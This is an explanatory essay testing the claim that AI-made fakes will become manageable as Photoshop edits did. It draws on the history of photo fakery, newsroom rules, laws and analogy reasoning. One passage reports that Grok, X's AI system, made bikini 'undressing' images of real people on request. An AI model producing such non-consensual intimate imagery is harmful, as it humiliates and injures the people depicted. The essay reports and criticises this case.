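# When the Comparison Between AI Fakery and Photo Editing Goes Wrong

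## What is the argument from photo editing, and who makes it?

Photo-editing software lets a person alter a digital photograph by hand, such as by removing an object, lightening a face, or pasting in a figure from another picture. The best-known program, Adobe Photoshop, was released in 1990, and its name has become a verb for the practice. Generative AI is software that learns from many examples and produces new images, sound, video or text on request. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) includes written testimony to the US Senate by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He explained that a model learns statistical relationships between images and the text that describes them, and can then generate a new image from a description in ordinary language. The user doesn't have to find and edit photographs, as a Photoshop user of the 1990s did.

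A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. The word comes from the name of a Reddit user who in 2017 put celebrities' faces onto bodies in pornographic videos, according to *Deepfake 2024*, a January 2024 article in the Journal of National Security Law & Policy. The article leaves open whether a deepfake video differs much from one altered with older software, except that the AI version takes less time and needs no existing footage. There are also plenty of cheap fakes, which are misleading pictures or videos made without AI, for example by cropping, slowing down or false captioning.

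The Photoshop argument is the claim that AI fakery will become manageable because photo editing did. People often make it in reply to worries about AI-made fakes, saying that society had the same fears about Photoshop and got over them. It appears so often in comment threads that the technology site The Verge devoted an episode of its podcast *Decoder* to it, *Why AI image editing isn't "just like Photoshop"*. The episode's introduction acknowledges that the new tools are "in some cases the same" as the old.

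### The argument in steps

Few of the people who use the argument spell it out. In full it runs something like this:

1. Photo editing raised the same fears that AI fakery raises now.
2. Society nonetheless reached a manageable equilibrium: a lasting state in which a kind of fakery continues but habits, rules and tools limit its harm at a tolerable cost.
3. Public awareness and professional norms brought that equilibrium about.
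4. AI tools are similar to photo editing in the respects that matter.
5. So AI fakery will become manageable too.

The premise about awareness and norms is easy to leave out, but the argument is much weaker without it. Unless we know why photo editing turned out tolerably, we have only one case that went well. If awareness was the cause, we can ask whether it will work again for, say, a phone call in a relative's cloned voice. "The respects that matter" are then whatever features of photo editing allowed awareness and norms to work.

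People draw three different conclusions from these premises and often treat them as one: that the harm will not be catastrophic, that nobody needs a new law or safeguard, and that AI adds nothing new. PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* (2024) separates two such arguments. The first is that people feared Photoshop and society has not collapsed, so fears about AI deserve less attention. The second is that fake photographs are not new. The article finds some appeal in both but rejects the comparison.

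"Not catastrophic" needs the least evidence. It is compatible with serious harm to particular people, and even with new laws being the reason things stayed bearable. "No new law or safeguard" needs much more, because awareness and norms must have been enough by themselves for photo editing and must be enough again for AI fakery. "Nothing new" is an odd conclusion because it is the strongest form of the similarity premise. It means that the marginal risk, the harm a new tool adds to what people could already do with existing tools, given existing defences, is about zero. If that were right, the argument wouldn't need the story about adaptation, because society would have finished adapting years ago.

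### Westling's case for leaving deepfakes alone

Jeffrey Westling made an early and unusually complete version of the argument in *Deep Fakes*, which he wrote for Techdirt in late January 2019, when he was a policy associate at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He starts with the fears of 1990, the year Photoshop was released, when a Newsweek article called "When Photographs Lie" predicted that governments with something to hide would no longer need to worry about photographers. Westling concedes that trust in photographs eroded, quoting Fred Ritchin, a former picture editor of The New York Times Magazine, and agrees that nobody can now maintain that the camera never lies. But he argues that the public caught on to photo editing, so the crisis of truth did not arrive.

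In Westling's account, people learned what photo-editing software could do from conspicuous fakes, including Time magazine's darkened mugshot of O.J. Simpson in 1994 and years of retouched models on fashion covers. They then relied on other signs, such as whether they trusted the source, and publishers who wanted that trust made rules and enforced them. He says no major law was necessary and that "society adapted on its own." He expected people to adapt to deepfakes in the same way. Crude fakes from phone apps and the outcry over fake pornography would educate viewers, and BuzzFeed had already released a fake video of Barack Obama as a public warning.

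The Simpson example supports Westling's argument less than it seems to. He reports that Newsweek ran the unaltered mugshot at the same time, and that the two magazines sat side by side on supermarket shelves, where anyone could compare them. The example shows that people objected to an edit once they could see it, but it provides little evidence on whether they learned to suspect edits when they had no original to compare.

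Westling also makes a concession that later users of the argument tend to drop. He writes that anyone with a smartphone can make a deepfake, which was not true of Photoshop, so there may be more fakes in circulation. Fakes can also travel faster, because far more people share news over the internet than did in the 1990s. He accepts that deepfakes may bring new harms, so he does not hold the "nothing new" conclusion strictly, even though his article says early on that deepfakes "are really nothing new". He argues instead that legislators should not rush, because society will find ways to mitigate any new harms on its own. But he never connects this conclusion to his concession about scale. He offers mainly the precedent itself as a reason to think that a remedy which worked on magazine covers will work on a much larger supply of fakes.

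Westling came closer to giving a reason a month later in Techdirt's *Deception & Trust* (2019). He argued that critics overrate realism because people decide what to believe largely by who shared it and what they already think. He cited a study in which participants trusted an article more when someone they trusted had shared it, and recalled supporters of Donald Trump who insisted that a photograph of his inauguration showed a fuller crowd than it did. If belief works this way, making a fake more realistic helps its maker less than one would suppose.

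This is a good point about marginal risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier article, in which an educated public protects itself by asking whether the source is trustworthy. If people accept things from friends more or less regardless of quality, as claimed here, they would also believe a fake that a cousin forwards in good faith.

### Altman's "on steroids"

The AI industry's best-known use of the comparison came on 16 May 2023, when Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that the exchange began with text rather than pictures. Senator Josh Hawley cited a paper suggesting that large language models, the systems that generate text, could predict how people would answer opinion surveys. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments might use such predictions to influence voters.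 Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern, and named "one-on-one" interactive disinformation in particular.

Then he brought up Photoshop. He said people were fooled for a while and "then pretty quickly developed an understanding that images might be Photoshopped." He added, "This will be like that, but on steroids." He said coping with it would take "a combination of companies doing the right thing, regulation, and public education."

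Altman accepts the story about photo editing, including the part about public awareness, but he changes the similarity premise. He says AI fakery resembles photo editing but is much bigger. He told Hawley that he was nervous, that some regulation would be "quite wise", and that people need to know when they are talking to an AI or looking at content that might come from one. Anyone who cites him for the view that people will simply adjust leaves out half of what he said.

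Altman's version also has a gap. Knowing that a photograph may be doctored offers some defence, but it is not obvious that similar knowledge protects a voter talking to a system that models their opinions and adjusts what it tells them. PetaPixel's *DALL-E Boss Expects AI Will be Like Photoshop on 'Steroids'*, published the next day, reported his remark as a comparison between AI images and Photoshop, which is the easier case, though it included his call for regulation.

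### Weatherbed's list of rebuttals

By August 2024 the reply had become common enough for The Verge to publish an article that readers could paste into comment threads as a standing answer. Jess Weatherbed, in *Hello, you're here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop* (2024), took four versions of it in turn:

- To the claim that people could already do this in Photoshop, she replies with a worked example. Suppose someone wants a photograph to suggest that its subject has a drug problem. By hand, they need a computer, software (Photoshop alone cost $263.88 a year), pictures of drug paraphernalia with the right lighting and angle, and the skill to cut, blend and shade them in. Her colleague Chris Welch did it on a Google Pixel 9 phone by tapping an area of a photo and asking for a syringe of red liquid and some lines of crumbled chalk.
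- To the claim that people will adapt, she answers that those who spend their time on technology forums can spot signs that others miss, and that the signs are vanishing as the tools improve. Once everything might be fake, it also becomes harder to prove that anything is real.
- To the claim that Photoshop lowered barriers too and "we ended up being fine", she answers that we didn't. Retouching spread impossible standards of beauty; in 2003 the British edition of GQ slimmed Kate Winslet on its cover without her knowledge. Weatherbed cites a 2020 study in which 71 percent of Instagram users edited their selfies with the app Facetune before posting, and another in which media images lowered women's and girls' body image by the same amount whether or not a label disclosed the editing.
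- To the claim that laws will protect us, she points out that these would probably be laws about speech, which have to separate abuse from art, commentary and parody. Meanwhile people had already used AI tools to manipulate voters and to undress pictures of children.

The Pixel demonstration is strong evidence against the claim that AI fakery is "nothing new", at least for still images, and anyone with the phone could repeat it. It doesn't show how much more harm follows when fakes get easier to make. The reply about adaptation is weaker. It is a prediction that ordinary viewers will fail to keep up, with no measurement of how often they are fooled. Its political example, Trump's false accusation that Kamala Harris had manipulated the size of her rally crowds, involves someone dismissing a genuine picture as fake rather than viewers believing a fake one.

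Weatherbed's point about beauty standards is the most awkward one for Westling, because he uses the same material. He says retouched covers made the public aware of photo editing, while she says they went on doing harm after the public knew. Both can be right. If labeling a picture doesn't change how it affects the viewer, awareness may work fairly well against deception but poorly against other harms. In that case, photo editing became manageable in one respect but not in another, and "we ended up being fine" is too coarse to base a prediction on.

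The last view she criticizes, that legislation will solve the problem, contradicts Westling's view that society needs no legislation.

### The argument in 2026

In January 2026, a version of the comparison came up in a dispute over who was to blame for images made with Grok, the AI system built into the social network X. Users had been asking Grok to replace the clothes of people in photographs with bikinis. Such images are, or come very close to being, non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a person, real or faked, made or shared without their agreement. Elon Musk, who owns X, replied that Grok makes images "only according to user requests", in a statement reproduced in TechRadar's *It will refuse to produce anything illegal*. X's safety team warned that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

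Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is culpable in Grok's undressing fiasco* reads this as a claim that Grok is a neutral tool. It objects that the comparison fails because Photoshop does not automatically publish what its users make, whereas Grok posted its images straight to X. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) that the company itself creates the new material, so it can be liable alongside the user. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* calls the practice disgusting, but notes that rival generators can do the same thing and so can Photoshop, with more effort.

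The neutral-tool defence is about who is responsible, while the Photoshop argument is about whether society will cope. Both assume that AI fakery is similar to photo editing, and the Grok case is hard for both to answer. A picture edited to undress someone can humiliate her even if nobody believes it is real, so public awareness, the remedy Westling's forecast depends on, gives her little protection.

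Defenders had an easier year where the worry was deception. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Techdirt, 20 August 2026), Mike Masnick wrote that the fear of deepfakes fooling people had been "largely overhyped", as the site had predicted, and linked to Westling's second article. He said most AI-altered content "has been rightly called out as such", and criticised the European Union for requiring companies to mark AI output in response to a threat that, in his view, never really materialised. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued similarly that people have warned about deepfakes at every election since 2018, but that deepfakes have not significantly harmed any of them. Academics including the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote and the misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier have also argued for calm.

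Masnick no longer relies much on the Photoshop comparison. He treats the 2019 forecast as one that events have now tested, and a track record, if it holds up, is better evidence than an analogy. But this record is about deception, and his step from "this has not been much of a problem" to "the labelling rule is a mistake" also assumes that the record would have looked much the same with or without rules. American legislators did not wait to find out for sexual deepfakes. Reason Foundation's *Deepfakes, AI, and existing laws* counts thirty-nine states with laws on intimate or erotic deepfakes. Reason, also a free-market think tank, fairly describes them as extensions of existing laws, but legislatures still had to pass them, so society did not adapt on its own.

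Photo editing and generative AI have been merging. Photoshop 2027, which Adobe released in November 2026, lets users edit a picture by typing a request. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) reports that the newspaper has told its freelance photographers not to use the program on assignment, because its AI features may work in ways users don't notice and may leave data in the file that identifies a photograph as AI-generated. "Just like Photoshop" can now mean "just like generative AI", which would make the argument circular. The comparison is informative only if "Photoshop" means the older program, in which a person made the changes by hand.

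## How did societies adapt to photo editing?

People faked photographs for well over a century before Adobe released Photoshop, and from time to time someone declared that photographs could no longer be trusted. Two premises of the Photoshop argument come from this history. The first is that photo editing reached a manageable equilibrium, and the second is that awareness and norms produced it. Westling's claim that society managed without major legislation also depends on this history.

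### The alarms of 1869, 1985 and 1990

In the 1860s William Mumler, an American photographer, sold "spirit photographs", portraits in which a faint ghost seemed to stand behind the sitter. He made them by exposing the same plate more than once. In 1869 he faced a hearing in New York on charges of larceny and fraud. The prosecution showed that one of his ghosts, who appeared in both Boston and New York pictures, was a living person. The judge suspected a trick but found the case unproven and dropped the charges, according to the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*.

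A columnist in the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The columnist feared for private reputations, since a faker could now show the famous preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's arms, and for future historians, who would not know which pictures to believe. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) compares the column with recent warnings about deepfakes. But trust in photographs grew. *I believe in faking* (Tucher, 2017) quotes a former president of the Photographers' Association of America, who said in 1899 that people regarded the camera's work as "the embodiment of the truth".

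In July 1985 the magazine Whole Earth Review announced the end of photography "as evidence of anything" on a cover with a photograph of flying saucers over San Francisco. The saucers were thrift-shop plates decorated with model-kit parts, and a technician had added them to a street scene with a computerized retouching machine. In the accompanying article, Brand, Kelly and Kinney imagined a lawyer getting a photograph of his client in a motel bedroom thrown out of court because nobody could prove it was real. Kevin Kelly argued that a hundred years of reliable photography had been an anomaly. He thought readers would now have to judge a picture as they judge text, by who published it.

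*Photographs that lie* (Lasica, 1989) quoted the Sacramento Bee's director of photography, who thought that photographs might stop being a record of fact in three or four years. In 1990, Newsweek published the warning that Westling cites.

All of these forecasts failed as predictions about photographs in general. Newspapers and courts still use photographs. By 2008 the alarm had shifted to video, and Kelly (2008) reused the old headline in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*.

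Some of the forecasts were right. Stewart Brand wrote in 1985 that nearly everyone would soon be retouching photos digitally, which is roughly what happened. The New York World was also right that faked photos could damage private reputations, as later happened to many women.

Some of the warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. National Geographic had digitally shifted one of the pyramids at Giza to fit its vertical cover. In February 1985 its editor defended this in a letter to a reader, arguing that a slightly different camera position would have produced the same picture. Brand bet that within a year public pressure would force the magazine to promise not to edit the content of its photographs. By 1989 its associate art director, Jan Adkins, was telling Lasica that, for the sake of credibility, the magazine would never again digitally move a wonder of the world, or delete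 or add anything. If complaints brought about that change, the fact that the warnings didn't come true is poor evidence that people can safely ignore such warnings.

### How newspapers came to reject faking

The norm against doctored news pictures is much older than Photoshop, and it took decades to form. In 1871, the French army crushed the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government that had held the city for some weeks. The portrait photographer Eugène Appert then issued a series called "Crimes of the Commune". He hired actors to restage killings in his studio, pasted cutouts of them onto photographs of the real streets, and put the heads of known Communards on their bodies. State censorship was one of the earliest responses to political photo fakery. The French government later banned Appert's pictures for "disturbing the public peace", according to the Met's *Recreations of the Fall of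 the Paris Commune*.

It's uncertain how many people Appert fooled. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), a short essay, says the pictures seem to have convinced much of the French public. In a longer paper, Habgood-Coote calls the matter unclear, but thinks it likely that people who knew nothing of photographic tricks took the pictures seriously.

Newspapers of the time had no rule against altering pictures. Until the 1880s they couldn't print photographs directly, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. Halftone printing, which breaks a photograph into tiny dots of ink, made hand copying unnecessary, but printers kept improving pictures. Habgood-Coote quotes Stephen Horgan, who wrote in 1884 that all photographs were altered in some way before they reached the newspaper.

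Tucher, a historian of journalism, traces how the use of the word "fake" changed between about 1885 and 1910. At first reporters used it cheerfully to mean adding color to a story. One trade journal defended turning a "washed-out blonde" of 23 into a charming brunette of 16, on the grounds that readers would prefer her. By the late 1890s, reporters who wanted to be seen as professionals had committed themselves to verifiable fact, and "fake" had become an insult. Commercial photographers then proudly adopted the word to describe artistic skill that no amateur with a Kodak could match. "I believe in faking," one of them told a convention in 1902, reportedly to great applause.

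Editors had long preferred artists' drawings because a camera could record only what was in front of it. When news photography became a profession, its members built their reputation on that limitation, arguing that an artist could draw a rhinoceros from an armchair but a photographer had to have been there. Trade journals helped by exposing other people's fakes, such as a newspaper's picture of a suicide, for which it had paid a young woman ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds. The journals mostly ignored minor alterations to snow and sky, which nearly everyone made.

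In Tucher's account, photographers gave up faking largely because rejecting it gave them a profession, though better cameras and a public taste for realism also helped. This explains well why people with careers to protect adopted a norm against faking, but it gives no reason to expect people without such careers to adopt one.

Even the press did not always follow the norm. The New York Evening Graphic, a tabloid that started in 1924, specialized in "composographs", staged and pasted pictures of events that no camera had recorded. In 1925 Leonard Rhinelander, a rich white New Yorker, sought to annul his marriage on the ground that his wife had hidden her race. She had to bare part of her body so that the jury could judge the color of her skin. No cameras were allowed in the jury room, so the Graphic photographed a bare-backed model in a mock-up of it, and its artists pasted on the heads of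 the judge, the lawyers and Rhinelander. Readers hardly punished the fake. American Heritage's *The Rhinelander Trial* puts the extra sales that day at 100,000 copies. The paper did go out of business in 1932, according to History Matters, a George Mason University website.

### How newsrooms enforced the rule

By the time Photoshop appeared, most American newspapers already forbade retouching news photographs, and faking one was grounds for dismissal (Lasica, 1989). Newsrooms only had to extend this rule from the age of film to cover the new software. The Asbury Park Press in New Jersey did so after an editor removed a man from the middle of a news photo and filled the gap with a copied piece of wall. This history differs from Westling's account, in which the public caught on to the software and publishers then made rules to keep readers' trust.

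Magazines were laxer. By 1989, an estimated 10 percent of color photographs in American publications had some digital retouching. Rolling Stone had erased a pistol and holster from a cover picture of the actor Don Johnson because its editor disliked handguns. Lasica describes the distinction that made this respectable. A documentary photograph must show what happened, while a "photo illustration" may be as artificial as a painting, as long as readers can tell which they are looking at.

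Time magazine got into trouble on that point. In 1985 its chief of operations assured Kelly that Time did not "mess with or doctor photographs". He said that if Mikhail Gorbachev had a birthmark on his head, the magazine wouldn't remove it. Nine years later, Time ran a darkened mugshot of O.J. Simpson on its cover. The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For \`Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994) quoted a spokeswoman who insisted that Time had not meant to mislead anyone and that the cover was an illustration. The managing editor explained in Time that he had commissioned the artist Matt Mahurin to work from the police photograph, and had seen the result as "an icon of tragedy". He denied any racial intent, said he deeply regretted the offence, and added that he had never been so wrong about how people would receive a cover. The penalty was public embarrassment for an editor who had thought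 he was following the rules.

On 31 March 2003, the front page of the Los Angeles Times carried a photograph of a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians to take cover near Basra. Several civilians in the background appeared twice. The photographer, Brian Walski, admitted that he had combined two pictures, taken moments apart, to improve the composition. The newspaper's *Editor's Note* said that he had broken its policy against altering the content of news photographs and that the paper had dismissed him. When the American Journalism Review asked Walski whether a reminder of the policy would have helped, he said there were "no gray areas here".

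Walski knew the rule and broke it anyway, and his editors printed the result. The system worked only after publication, because he had left duplicate figures in the picture and had a job he could lose. A cleaner composite might have gone unnoticed, so we can't infer from the famous dismissals how many fakes went undetected.

World Press Photo, the most prestigious competition in photojournalism, gives a better idea of how well the rule holds. It requires photographers in its final rounds to submit their original camera files, so its experts can compare before and after. In 2015 it disqualified 20 percent of the finalists, mostly for excessive processing, as Tucher reports. That was almost three times as many as the year before, according to The Intercept's *How Photography Can Destroy Reality* (2015). The organizers then published a detailed code, but the next year's figure was still 16 percent.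 Excessive processing can mean darkening part of a scene until details vanish, so not all of these photographers were inventing events, but they failed even though they knew the rules and knew that somebody would check.

### Laws and technical blocks

Westling's claim about legislation is roughly right for news photographs. But legislators and central banks acted deliberately on other kinds of altered images, and some did so early.

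The clearest legal response to photo editing concerned sexual images of children. In 1996, six years after Photoshop's release, the US Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which among other things banned pictures altered to make an identifiable child appear to engage in sexual conduct. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down broader parts of the act that covered images made without any real child. The ban on altered pictures of real children survived because nobody had challenged it. The PROTECT Act of 2003 kept that ban and replaced one of the rejected parts with a narrower rule on computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. This was major legislation on photo editing, and public awareness that pictures can be altered could not have replaced it, because these pictures harm the child even if nobody believes they are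 real.

Israel and France passed laws on retouching models' bodies in advertisements. A 2012 Israeli law requires advertisers to disclose when they have edited a model to look thinner, and bars underweight models from advertisements. The French rule, which Weatherbed mentions, took effect in October 2017. It requires the words "photographie retouchée" on commercial photographs in which a model's figure has been digitally slimmed or enlarged. Violators can be fined up to €37,500 or 30 percent of the advertising cost, whichever is higher.

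Copier and software makers added technical protections against counterfeiting. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, known as the EURion constellation, that color copiers detect and will not reproduce. In 2003 Adobe added a separate detector, supplied by a group of central banks, to Photoshop CS. When a user tries to open a good scan of a protected banknote, the program shows a warning instead of the image. Free programs such as GIMP have no such detector, so the block stops casual counterfeiters more than determined ones.

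Digital counterfeiting was a real threat. According to the US Secret Service, digitally made notes rose from under 1 percent of the counterfeits found in the United States in 1995 to nearly 40 percent in 2002. Yet the total stayed low, at an official estimate of one or two counterfeits for every 10,000 genuine notes. Special paper, watermarks, redesigned notes and long prison sentences were already in place, though nobody has separated their effects. The Photoshop detector came later, so it can't have been the cause.

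A reader commenting on Westling's article at Techdirt pointed out that this success would be hard to repeat because only governments may issue money, while anyone may make a video. Copiers can therefore refuse a short list of designs without inconveniencing many honest people, but no such list exists for photographs of people.

### The harms that never settled

In fashion and portraiture, professional norms favored retouching from the start. Nineteenth-century studios routinely removed wrinkles and blemishes, and Tucher quotes a portraitist of 1897 who saw no reason why a customer of sixty shouldn't look as near thirty as possible. Weatherbed recalls that GQ's editor defended the magazine's slimmed 2003 cover photo of Kate Winslet by saying it had altered her "no more than any other cover star". The Los Angeles Times also appealed to professional custom when it fired Walski that year, but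 the custom in news photography was against alteration.

There is little evidence that the labels France and Israel chose as a remedy work. Labels made no difference in the study cited by Weatherbed, and a series of experiments by the Australian psychologist Marika Tiggemann and her colleagues had similar results. Young women looked at fashion advertisements with and without a notice of digital alteration, and the notices generally failed to reduce the women's dissatisfaction with their own bodies. A likely reason is that people compare themselves with a picture before they consider whether it is accurate, or regardless of whether they think it is, so correcting their belief about its accuracy does little to prevent the harm.

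Faked nudes also predate AI. Noelle Martin, an Australian, was 18 when she searched for her own photograph online in 2012 and found that strangers had edited her face onto pornographic pictures. No editor could dismiss the people responsible. She campaigned for a change in the law, and in 2017, 27 years after Photoshop's release, the state of New South Wales made it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including altered ones. It is hard to call the years in between an equilibrium for adult victims, since they were being harmed and few people in power had noticed.

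Scientific journals appear to have published manipulated images even though they have editors, expert reviewers and severe penalties for fraud. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang examined 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Bik checked the figures by eye for images that appeared more than once but supposedly showed different experiments. About 3.8 percent of the papers contained such images, and at least half of those papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation, such as a rotated or retouched copy. The true rate of manipulation may well be higher, because this method catches only duplicates that a person can see.

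The rate ranged from 0.3 percent at the Journal of Cell Biology, which had been screening the figures in accepted papers since 2002, to over 12 percent at the worst journal. The comparison is observational, and careful authors may prefer careful journals, but it suggests that checking pictures before publication works better than relying on authors to know the rules.

### What kept fakes in check

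Public awareness comes first in Westling's explanation, and it did matter, mainly because people who knew about retouching complained to editors. There is much less sign that it helped anyone judge a picture on its own. Some of Mumler's sitters went on believing in their ghosts despite the expert witnesses. In the 1930s a historian still took Appert's montages for real photographs of staged scenes. Most of the protection came from six other sources:

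- Cost kept digital fakery out of most people's hands until about 1990. The machine behind the flying saucers cost over $1 million, and in 1989 publishers were paying between $300,000 and $2 million for such systems. By then, though, simpler editing programs already ran on an $8,000 personal computer.
- Skill remained scarce after the price had fallen. The saucer cover took a laser scanner and a trained operator six hours, and Brand thought a painter would have made it more convincing. Photoshop made the tools cheap, but users still had to match light, edges and perspective by hand.
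- Gatekeepers chose which pictures reached a large audience. They did best when they had something to compare a picture with, like the camera files at World Press Photo, and they have no hold over a picture that someone posts directly online.
- Professional penalties deterred people who had a reputation or a salary at stake. They worked in news, where the trade condemned alteration, and failed in fashion, where the trade expected it.
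- Law dealt with some of the harms that don't depend on deception, above all sexual images of children. It came much later for adults.
- Technical blocks worked on banknotes, which have a few fixed designs and only one lawful maker.

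## When is an older technology a fair guide to a newer one?

An insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old man is to reach 80. He smokes and runs marathons. Records of 60-year-old men give one figure, records of smokers a lower one and records of marathon runners a higher one, and he belongs in all three groups. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict how a new case will turn out. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many such sets, and the forecast depends on which one the forecaster chooses. Theories that define probability as a frequency face this problem, and Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that their main rivals face versions of it as well.

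Insurers can cope with the reference class problem because they make thousands of forecasts. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one individual's probability from making many such predictions at once, where statistics can help much more. A company that keeps overestimating how long smokers live will notice and correct its figures. Generative AI arrives only once, so we have no series of outcomes to check our choice of reference class against.

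### One tool, four forecasts

The Photoshop argument compares AI fakery with only one older technology. An app that turns a typed request into a video of a real person talking resembles photo editing because its output is a doctored picture, but it also resembles other technologies. People can send the videos out in bulk, as spammers do with email. The company behind the app could design it to refuse some requests, as copier makers designed their machines to refuse to copy banknotes. A caller can also use the app to impersonate someone, as callers do when they make a phone display a false number.

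| Class | How it turned out | Forecast for the app |
|---|---|---|
| Photo editing | Newsrooms kept most doctored pictures out of the news, while retouched bodies and faked nudes went on | Publishers will hold the line, and private victims will wait years for help |
| Email spam | The flood never stopped, but filters keep most of it out of inboxes | Fakes will be everywhere, and software will stop most of them before anyone sees them |
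| Color copying of banknotes | Machines refused to copy the notes, and counterfeits stayed rare | Companies will block the worst uses, and only determined fakers will get through |
| Faked caller numbers | The faking went on, and many people stopped answering calls from strangers | Fakes will stay common, and people will stop trusting genuine video calls |

All four classifications are correct, but they lead to forecasts that range from fairly optimistic to rather bleak. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore pick the class that gives it. Narrowing a class also changes the forecast, because photo editing in newspapers went much better than editing women's faces onto pornography.

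The banknote forecast is the easiest to reject, because the earlier success depended on banknotes coming in a short list of designs, and faces don't.

### Similarities that count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the basic form of an argument from analogy. It starts from known similarities between an older case and a newer one, and concludes that the newer case shares some further feature of the older one. When AI fakery is compared to photo editing, the further feature is that the trouble became manageable.

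Counting similarities and subtracting differences is a poor way to judge an argument from an older technology to a newer one, because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a deliberately silly example. "Has the same color as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but nobody should conclude from this that lines of the same length do too.

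Courts face the problem whenever they decide how far a precedent reaches. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, partly because she had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and even knew about the defects. The law grouped these cases by whether the victim could have checked for the danger, even though a lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

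Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, gave an account of this in 1966. She distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between the two cases, and vertical relations hold within one case, between its features and its outcome. For Hesse, a good analogy needs three things:

- The two cases must share observable features.
- Within the older case, those features must be causally connected to the outcome.
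- Nobody must have shown that the newer case lacks the essential features and causes of the older one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these requirements as a little too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, which was attracted to points. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, but his argument was still reasonable, and he ended it by calling for an experiment. People who use the Photoshop argument can't rely on this exception so easily. They have one precedent with mixed results and no experiment to run, so they need to identify a causal link.

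Paul Bartha's 2010 version also has two requirements but is more flexible. First, there must be a clear connection, causal or not, between the shared features and the outcome in the older case. That connection determines which features are critical. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the newer case, which means that no critical feature is known to be missing. Bartha calls a missing critical feature a critical disanalogy. Differences that played no part in the earlier outcome can be ignored. For example, Photoshop first reached its users on floppy disks, but this had no effect on its social history.

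### A test by mechanism

Bartha's conditions give a test of the Photoshop argument that anyone can apply to one harm at a time. The first step is to find out what contained the harm when people edited photographs by hand. The second is to check whether that mechanism still works when the fake comes from generative AI. If it does, the precedent supports a calm forecast for that harm, regardless of how new the technology looks or how similar the pictures are. Otherwise, a calm forecast has to rest on something else, such as a new defence that does the same job.

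The history of photo editing shows which limits on fakery to check: cost, skill, gatekeepers, professional penalties, laws, technical blocks and, to a lesser extent, public awareness. Most of these depended on circumstances that AI might change. For example, editors could keep up with fakes partly because making them took money and skill, so there were fewer to catch. Editors also never see a fake that is made for one person and sent straight to her phone. Awareness protects people only if they can tell which items to doubt or have some way to check.

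The comparison with photo editing can therefore hold for one fake and fail for another made with the same software. If a staff photographer hands in an AI-altered war picture, the newspaper can still demand the original camera file and dismiss him. An employee has neither safeguard when a stranger sends her a fake video of her manager asking her to transfer money.

The test is only as good as our knowledge of what contained the older fakes, and for some harms, such as counterfeiting, nobody has separated the causes. If a mechanism that contained older fakes fails against newer ones, we lose a reason for optimism, but that doesn't prove disaster will follow. Some harms of photo editing were never contained, and for those, a close match between the two technologies suggests that the newer one will cause similar harm.

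### The best case for expecting a false alarm

A defender of the Photoshop argument may think all this analysis is misleading, because people who study a new technology closely can always find something unprecedented about it, and those who studied earlier technologies usually did too. It might be wiser to ignore the details and ask how often fears of this kind have come true, an approach forecasters call the outside view.

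Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, has collected some of the best material on this question. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the American pediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Preston compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Novels had caused similar alarm in the 18th century, and comic books, television, video games and social media did so later.

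Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A society starts to worry about a new technology, usually on behalf of its children. Politicians take up the worry, which has few downsides for them, and pass the search for answers to scientists. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start over. Their evidence comes too slowly to guide policy, and the cycle restarts when another technology arrives.

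Her sources also show that knowing about the pattern helps little. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, observed that films, cars, telephones and cheap paperbacks had all frightened parents in much the same way as radio. She still thought radio was worse, because "no locks will keep this intruder out". The most persuasive point in favor of the outside view is that claims that "this time is different" have a poor track record.

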